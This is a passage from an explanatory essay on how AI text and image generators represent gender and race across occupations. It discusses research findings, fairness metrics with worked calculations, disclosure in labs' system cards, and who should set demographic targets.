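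If a model always produces the likelier gender, a target such as 40% women is very hard to reach by adjusting its probabilities. Raising the probability of a woman from 20% to 49% would still produce only men, but at 51% every picture would show a woman. This may be why vague requests for diversity have sometimes taken image generators from no women to almost all women.

### More women in the same order

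A uniform shift can also leave stereotypes in place. If a model adds 20 percentage points to women's share of every occupation, carpenter remains the most male job on the list and secretary the most female.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten language models each write the openings of 75 stories about people in each of 106 occupations, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Across the ten models, women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men were at least 80% in only five. Yet when the occupations were ranked by their share of men, the order was closer to people's stereotypes than to the order in the American workforce.

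They measured the resemblance with Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order every pair of occupations. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Leaving ties aside, a tau of t means that the rankings agree on a fraction (1 + t)/2 of the pairs. Averaged over the ten models, tau was 0.56 for the workforce and 0.65 for stereotypes, or agreement on about 78% and 82% of pairs.

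The difference had the same direction in all ten models, but it was sometimes tiny, as with GPT-4o, where the two figures were 0.54 and 0.57. The stereotype ranking came from ratings published in 2003. The official statistics often combine jobs that the raters judged separately, such as writer and author, and the resulting ties may have somewhat lowered the agreement with the workforce. The evidence that the models follow stereotypes instead of facts is therefore weaker than the evidence that adding women did not remove the stereotyped order.

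Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra women come from alignment training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They compare the newer models with GPT-2 XL, which had no such training and made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL is from 2019 and also differs from the newer models in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of alignment.

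*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports a better test, using OLMo 3, whose makers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. The base model has learned only to continue text. The next three versions add, in turn, training on sample answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks that a computer can check. Each version wrote 2,400 stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told the workers' gender.

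The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the base model after the first stage of further training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model split an occupation evenly, about 76% of its characters would be women after the third stage. Occupation had a much larger effect than training, with the odds of a woman over a thousand times as high for secretaries as for carpenters.

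This supports part of Chen and colleagues' explanation, but some of the first and largest jump may come from the prompt's wording, which Gadhia and colleagues had to change for the base model because it cannot follow instructions. The three later figures are also too imprecise to show a clear rise from one stage to the next. More importantly, the base model already gave women more than their share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations, so alignment cannot have created the whole excess. The sample answers do not explain the increase either, since they contain only 7.7% more words for women than for men and mostly associate the 15 occupations with men.

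Image generators have tended to err in the other direction. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and a classifier labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Even in ten jobs traditionally associated with women, it labelled 57.6% as men. In one version's pictures, only 22% of social workers were women, compared with 82% in the workforce. This is a shift towards men, because exaggerating the workforce's imbalance would have produced more than 82% women.

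The newest of the four versions showed the fewest men, at 70.1%, but the one before it showed the most, at 81.0%. In a small comparison, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed fewer men than these older open models. Still, a company that gave its chatbot and image generator the same instruction to show more women could improve one and worsen the other.

### How the system describes them

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, separately examine who appears in a model's output and how the model portrays them. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 write biographies and personas for 63 occupations. Women outnumbered men overall, even in many jobs that men dominate, but women's share increased little in manual trades such as plumbing and carpentry. Non-binary people never appeared in the output of GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1.

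To compare the descriptions, Mickel and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They generated texts without specifying a gender and sorted them by the pronouns and titles the model had used.
2. For each occupation, they found the words that were significantly more common in the texts about women or in those about men.
3. They did the same for texts in which the prompt had named a gender.
4. They measured whether the words from step 2 were closer in meaning to the words for named women or for named men.

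If a model described women and men alike, the two sets of words from step 2 would be equally close to both. Instead, words about empathy, care and appearance were more typical of the women, and most words about sport were typical of the men. From GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4o-mini, women became more common, but the differences in wording grew on average. One stereotype was reversed, with words about family more typical of the men.

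Some of the other differences are harder to judge. Words about excellence, doctorates and resilience were also more typical of the women. Mickel and colleagues count these as harmful because they suggest that individual effort is enough to overcome injustice, but another reader might find them flattering. Judging the finding about appearance doesn't require such a theory, since few people think a female engineer's biography should say more about her looks than a man's would.

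Women can also appear often in stories but have the weaker roles. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five models from 2023. Half of the prompts involved a difference in power, such as a doctor treating a patient. For each group, they divided its share of subordinate characters by its share of dominant ones, so a ratio above 1 means the group more often had the weaker role.

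Women were slightly overrepresented relative to their share of the population, but in stories about work they were mostly subordinate characters. The ratio of subordinate to dominant characters was 3.75 for Asian women and 0.69 for White men. Most minority groups rarely appeared unless the prompt called for a subordinate character. In a count pooled across all the stories, those extra subordinate characters would have looked like an improvement.

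White characters were too common in these stories, whereas White workers were too rare in the personas that van der Linden and colleagues studied. The models were different, but the format may also have contributed to the difference in results. The model had to fill in an ethnicity field for each persona, while a story needed only a name. A model could therefore come closer to a target when filling in a form than in ordinary writing.

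Another measure is how much the descriptions vary. When Gadhia and colleagues specified a character's gender, the base model's stories about women were more varied in content than its stories about men. Further training reversed this because it made the stories about men much more varied but barely increased the variety of those about women. The stories showed no such difference when the model chose the gender itself, so a test that names the group can produce a different result from one that doesn't.

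### What debiased word vectors kept

Researchers found an early version of this problem in word vectors. They measured a word's bias as w · (he − she), where w is the word's vector. Removing the vector's component along the gender direction reduced this measure to zero, so "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the pattern remained after debiasing. They took the 500 words most associated with men before debiasing and the 500 most associated with women, then sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, where chance would give about 50%. A second debiasing method, which trained new vectors with gender confined to one removable number, did little better, at 85.6%.

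This happens because each vector has many components and the treatment removes only one, so the distances between most words barely change. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applicants could still learn to prefer words typical of men's CVs. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

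Some of that clustering is harmless. The words that leaned most towards women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which belong together for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. But Gonen and Goldberg found a similar pattern among professions. The more a profession had leaned towards men before debiasing, the more of its neighbours afterwards were words that had also leaned towards men (a correlation of 0.61 for the first method and 0.79 for the second).

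The experiment also shows only that the information survives, and a system might not use it. When Karvonen and Marks removed a similar direction inside language models that screened job applicants, the gaps in interview rates nearly disappeared. Researchers therefore have to test whether the remaining structure does harm in the task itself.

### Whether shares are still necessary

Supporters of share targets can accept all of this and still argue that the right shares are necessary, though not sufficient. A generator that draws no women cannot portray female developers well. Mickel and colleagues largely agree. They count absence as a harm in itself and warn against using their results to argue for leaving models as they are.

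They also warn that raising women's share can spread stereotypes. Suppose 30% of the female developers in a chatbot's stories fit a stereotype. If women's share of developers rises from 20% to 50%, the number of stereotyped women per hundred developers rises from 6 to 15, and the number of other women rises from 14 to 35. If each stereotyped portrait does harm by itself, the change has made things worse in one respect. If the harm depends instead on readers' overall impression of female developers, the change is harmless, because the same proportion of them fit the stereotype, and it may help by making female developers seem ordinary. Researchers cannot determine which is right by studying the output alone.

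The reply works best for a minimum share. Portraying women well requires including some of them, but not exactly 50. A set with 40 women who do the same range of work as the men seems less biased than a set with 50 women who are all assistants, and even an advocate of equal shares could prefer the first set.

An engineer could set targets for more shares, including women's share of the senior roles, which is what the complaint about assistants concerns. But the number of targets grows quickly. Two genders, four racial groups, three levels of seniority and five specialties give 2 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 120 combinations, more than a set of a hundred pictures can contain. Someone must also choose a reference for each new category.

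Many of the remaining faults are failures of symmetry. The biographies of women mention appearance more often than those of men in the same job. A rule requiring matching descriptions would forbid this without dictating what share of the biographies are about women, but it can also remove true details. A biography of a female developer might mention that she was the only woman on her team, which happens often in a profession that is 80% men. Mickel and colleagues caution that methods for reducing differences between groups can erase this kind of context.

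Salaries raise the same difficulty. Female software developers in the US earn about $14,000 a year less than male ones, according to the official figures that van der Linden and colleagues used. Three of their four models gave identical salaries to the fictional women and men they generated for this job. Equal salaries are inaccurate as a description of the labour market, but many people would say that salaries ought to be equal.

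## Who sets the target and how it can be declared and tested

An article on the labour market and a brochure for schoolchildren can both need pictures of software developers, but the same share of women may not suit both. Some researchers hold that no single target is correct for every use, and that whoever chooses a target should do so openly. The article could show 20 women among a hundred developers and the brochure 40 or 50, without contradiction.

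On this view, some targets are still better than others. A publisher who chose 95% men for the brochure should still give readers a reason.

The main argument for declaring a target is that it separates disagreement about the target from disagreement about whether the system meets it. Whether 40% is the right share of women depends on values and on what caused the present gap, but anyone with enough pictures can settle whether a generator produces that share. If a company announces only that it has reduced bias, a critic can't tell whether it missed its target or aimed for the wrong one. Bommasani and Liang defend their measure of bias partly on the grounds that it makes researchers state the reference.

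### From a declared target to a set of pictures

The tool that Nizam and Davis built, which lets users pick the target, shows what this involves in practice:

1. The user chooses equal shares, the statistics of a country or of the world, or shares of their own.
2. If the choice requires statistics, a language model returns a list of groups, their shares, its sources and a confidence score. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o.
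3. The tool divides the planned number of pictures among the groups in proportion to their shares, and rewrites the prompt for each group, for example as "a doctor who is Asian".
4. An image generator draws the pictures, and a program estimates the skin tone of each face.
5. The tool keeps a record of the target, the sources and the confidence score, so that an auditor can compare them with the result.

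In one example, the language model gives the proportions of doctors as 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other", with a confidence of 0.82. For 50 pictures, rounding gives 27 white, 10 Asian, 3 Black and 10 "Other" doctors. "Other" is a problem because it doesn't specify whom the image generator should draw.

Rounding also fails for small requests. A single picture would always show the largest group, so if a thousand users each asked for one picture of a doctor, they would all get a white doctor. With a target of 20% women, a user who asked for one picture of a developer would never get a woman. Choosing the group at random, with the target shares as probabilities, would avoid this.

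To score the result, Nizam and Davis add up the squared gaps between the output and the target:

E = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the pictures and qᵢ is its target share. Suppose the target is a third each for light, medium and dark skin, and the pictures come out 60% light, 30% medium and 10% dark. The error is

(0.600 − 0.333)² + (0.300 − 0.333)² + (0.100 − 0.333)² ≈ 0.071 + 0.001 + 0.054 ≈ 0.127

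A perfect match scores 0, and a set in which everyone has the same skin tone scores 0.667.

Across 30 occupations, a version of Stable Diffusion had an average error of 0.129 with plain prompts, close to the error in the worked example. With the tool set to equal shares, the error fell to 0.030. Two earlier debiasing methods overshot the target so far that they did worse than no intervention, with errors of 0.378 and 0.335. One of them, EntiGen, gave dark skin to 78% of the people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the generator responds more strongly to words for dark skin. EntiGen would have passed a test that checked only whether the pictures of doctors included more dark-skinned people.

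### When the statistics are missing or do not fit

No statistics office counts happy people by race, so for "a happy person" the language model is supposed to return a confidence score of zero. The tool then defaults to equal shares.

The tool also falls back to equal shares for "a person suspected of a crime", although arrest statistics exist. Nizam and Davis reject those statistics as a target because they partly reflect how the police behave. Plain prompts of this kind produced mostly darker skin, and the fallback brought each skin type to within 2 percentage points of an equal share. Few people would want a generator to copy arrest records, so rejecting them seems right. But the tool accepts labour statistics, which also reflect how employers behave. The designers have therefore judged which injustices disqualify a statistic, and a user who never looks at the settings will not notice.

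The tool's targets are also hard to check. The prompts use racial categories because official statistics do, but the evaluation measures skin tone, because a program can estimate skin tone from a picture but cannot reliably identify race. Race doesn't determine skin tone. A Latino person, for example, may have light, medium or dark skin, so a target of 25% Latino people does not imply any particular number of dark-skinned faces.

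For this reason, Nizam and Davis claim only that pictures shift in the expected direction when a target uses racial categories. Their error scores for occupations need the same caution. The prompts named racial groups in equal shares, but the scores measure how far the pictures were from equal shares of three skin-tone bands. A score of 0.030 therefore shows that skin tones became more even, but not how closely the pictures matched the target in the prompts. An auditor can use the records to check that the tool sent the right number of prompts for each group, but the generator may not have followed them.

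### How close is close enough

A target that can be checked also needs a rule for what counts as reaching it. In their survey of research on image generators, Smith and colleagues sort ideas of fairness into three families: demographic parity (a uniform target), proportional representation (a population-matched target) and performance parity (equal quality for every group). They distinguish target fairness, which means naming an ideal and measuring the distance from it, from threshold fairness, which also means specifying how much distance is acceptable. Most of the studies they reviewed either stop at target fairness or only measure a disparity. They name only two clear examples of threshold fairness, and three more that come close but don't set a threshold.

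The boundary between target fairness and threshold fairness is not always sharp. Naik and Nushi reported how many occupations came within 5 percentage points of the official share of women, but did not say how many would be enough. The survey lists their study under target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another.

Smith and colleagues want a pass mark when someone claims to have achieved fairness or when a system needs approval before release. Without one, engineers can present any reduction in a gap as success. A study that only explores how a generator behaves doesn't need a pass mark, and Smith and colleagues don't ask for one.

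A statistical test can show whether chance is a plausible explanation for a gap. Suppose ten pictures show six people with light skin, three with medium and one with dark. The error is 0.127, as in the example above, but a generator that gave each skin tone the same odds would have an error at least that large about 18% of the time. With 50 pictures in the same proportions, a fair generator would produce such a result less than once in a thousand sets, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Even a fair generator would have an average error of about 0.013 with 50 independent pictures, so an error that small is no evidence of bias.

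Failing to find a difference from the target does not show that the output is close to it. An engineer who wanted to pass could test very few pictures. Conversely, with a million pictures, a generator that drew 40.2% women would differ significantly from a 40% target, even though the difference is too small to matter.

A tolerance band solves both problems. Suppose a company declares a target of 40% women among developers and accepts anything from 35% to 45%. It generates a set of pictures and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the underlying share, which is roughly

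p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of women in n pictures. The generator passes if the whole interval lies inside the band and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses an edge, the company needs more pictures.

If 40 of 100 pictures show women, the interval runs from about 30% to 50%, so the generator can't pass even though it hit its target exactly. Passing takes at least 369 pictures. With 1,000 pictures, any result between about 38% and 42% passes. These figures assume that the program or person counting the women makes no mistakes, which is optimistic.

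The width of the band is another value judgement. The formula that Kay and colleagues found for familiar occupations predicts that a difference of five points either way would change viewers' estimates by only about a third of a point. A band of 15 points either way around 35% would be useless, because it would include both the workforce share and equal shares. The company should fix the band before it sees the results, as Smith and colleagues recommend.

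### Mixed targets

People who cannot agree on a target can average the ones they prefer. One of the settings that Nizam and Davis tested does this:

q = αr + (1 − α)u

Here r is the retrieved share, u is the equal share, and α is the weight on the statistics. They used α = 0.5. For software developers, this would give 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35% women, halfway between the two targets.

This calculation is the same as for the corrective share, with 1 − α in place of the fraction of the gap that exclusion explains. Someone who believes that exclusion explains half of the gap also arrives at 35%. The two targets differ in their justification. A compromise requires no view about what caused the gap, but there is also no basis for choosing a half over a third. Someone who later learned that exclusion explained the whole gap would have to change a corrective target but could keep a compromise.

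The Fair Ranking track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, also used a mixture as its target. It combined each group's share of the relevant documents with its share of the world's population. Suppose 60% of the relevant articles are about Europe, which has about 9% of the world's people. With equal weights, the target for Europe would be 34.5%. A target based only on the relevant articles would preserve the gaps in what people have written, and one based only on population could require articles that do not exist.

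Multi-group proportional representation compares many groups and combinations of traits with a reference population and reports the largest gap. Combinations matter because a target can be met for each trait separately and missed for the traits together. A hundred pictures could show 50 women and 50 men, and 50 people with dark skin and 50 with light skin, without including a single dark-skinned woman. If dark-skinned women are a quarter of the reference population, the gap is 25 percentage points, even though gender and skin tone each match perfectly. Someone still has to choose the reference, which can be a real population, equal shares or a mixture. Smith and colleagues count a version for image generators among the three studies that come close to threshold fairness.

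### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish system cards or model cards, which are documents about their image generators and would be an obvious place to declare a target. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives far more detail than the company's later cards. OpenAI tested its new generator and the older DALL·E 3 on prompts that left gender and race open, such as "a doctor".

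| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Women in pictures of individuals | 14% | 21% |
| Women in pictures of groups | 35% | 44% |
| White people in pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Black people in pictures of individuals | 0% | 19% |
| Prompts for individuals that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender, individuals | 0.17 | 0.27 |

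Entropy measures how evenly the output is spread. For two genders, with p as the share of women, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if the shares are equal. The overall split of 79% men and 21% women would have an entropy of 0.74. The reported figure is 0.27, presumably because OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged. An entropy of 0.27 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5, so most prompts must have produced almost entirely men or almost entirely women.

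OpenAI denies that its figures imply a single "correct" balance. Yet it names entropy as one of its "key metrics for measuring progress", and entropy is highest at equal shares. Raising women's share of pictured developers from 20% to 50% would increase entropy from 0.72 to 1, which would count as progress even though the pictures would match the actual workforce less closely. OpenAI does not expect results at either extreme, so it may be aiming for a value below 1, but it does not specify one.

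OpenAI also hopes to eventually adapt pictures to the user's location. This could conflict with the entropy measure, because pictures matching a country where nearly everyone belongs to one racial group would have very low entropy for race.

The company set a more definite target for prompts that already determine the race and gender of the people shown, such as "the founding fathers". It expected no variation in either, and reported that the new generator's pictures matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. It still did not say what score would count as a pass.

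OpenAI's later cards, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 from April and the September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, include no demographic shares. In the September card, OpenAI does use statistical tests on pictures that break its rules. In a test with hostile prompts, 1.09% of the prompts got an unsafe picture past the main new model's safeguards, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor, and OpenAI acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI could also use such tests on the share of women in generated pictures of developers.

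Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) compares the model with competitors on image quality and editing, but does not report demographic shares for the people the model draws. It refers readers to the underlying language model's card for further safety details. Google DeepMind says it evaluates "representation" for a related generator, Nano Banana 2. The company may have internal targets, but outsiders cannot test its systems against targets they have not seen.

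### What openness leaves unsettled

A declared target can still be a bad one. To test how well their tool follows instructions, Nizam and Davis asked for pictures of people in high-status jobs, with a target of 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% white and 5% Asian people, and 43 of the 50 pictures showed the darkest skin type. The tool would also accept a target of no Black people, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that someone could use it to exclude groups. The error score would not reveal this, because it compares the pictures with the user's declared target.

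The retrieved figures may also be wrong, and Nizam and Davis warn that such errors can carry over into the pictures. The language model supplies both the statistics and the confidence score, so it may give an invented figure a high score. Sources help only if somebody checks them, and most people who want a picture of a doctor will not. A wrong figure may do more damage than an openly arbitrary target because it looks like a fact.

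Offering users a choice does not remove the default either. Suppose a generator shows women in 5% of its pictures of developers unless the user changes a setting, and one user in twenty changes it to 50%. If everyone makes the same number of pictures, women will appear in 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.25% of them, which is much closer to the default than to the 50% some users chose. A company that advertises user control is therefore responsible for the results when users leave the setting unchanged.

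### Who should choose

Users have the best claim to choose the target for a particular picture, since they know what it is for. A teacher who wants a class to see how few women work in computing needs different pictures from one who wants to encourage girls to apply. But other people may see the pictures, and users have no special authority over how those people come to think of women in computing. Users also cannot see what the system produces for its many other requests.

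The developer is well placed to set the target because it has to choose some default and can test the system on thousands of prompts before release. But a single company then decides how people in many countries appear, and it has a commercial interest in placating whoever complains loudest. Publishing the target would not remove that interest, but it would let outsiders notice if the target changed after a public controversy.

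A regulator can hold competing companies to the same rules and, in a democracy, answers to voters. However, a government that sets the shares decides how its citizens should appear in other people's pictures, and the next government may decide differently. The American order on "woke AI" shows how easily such rules become politically disputed. Requiring companies to publish their targets, the groups they count and their test results would carry less of this risk than requiring a fixed share, such as 40% women. The EU's AI Act requires representative training data for high-risk systems but likewise sets no shares.

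The groups shown in the pictures have the most at stake but usually have no say in the target. Female developers know better than an engineer with a table of percentages which portrayals are demeaning. But they do not all want the same target. Some might prefer that women make up 50% of the developers shown, to make the profession look open, and others 20%, so that nobody thinks the problem is solved. An organisation that speaks for them may represent only some of them, and girls who have not yet chosen a career are unlikely to belong to it.

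Groups also cannot each set their own share. If four groups each asked for at least 30% of the pictures, the total would be 120%, and somebody outside the groups would have to decide between them. Every group can be portrayed with more care, however, because doing so for one takes nothing from another. Consulting the groups will therefore probably help more with deciding which categories to count and which portrayals to avoid than with deciding whether 40 or 50 of a hundred pictured developers should be women.
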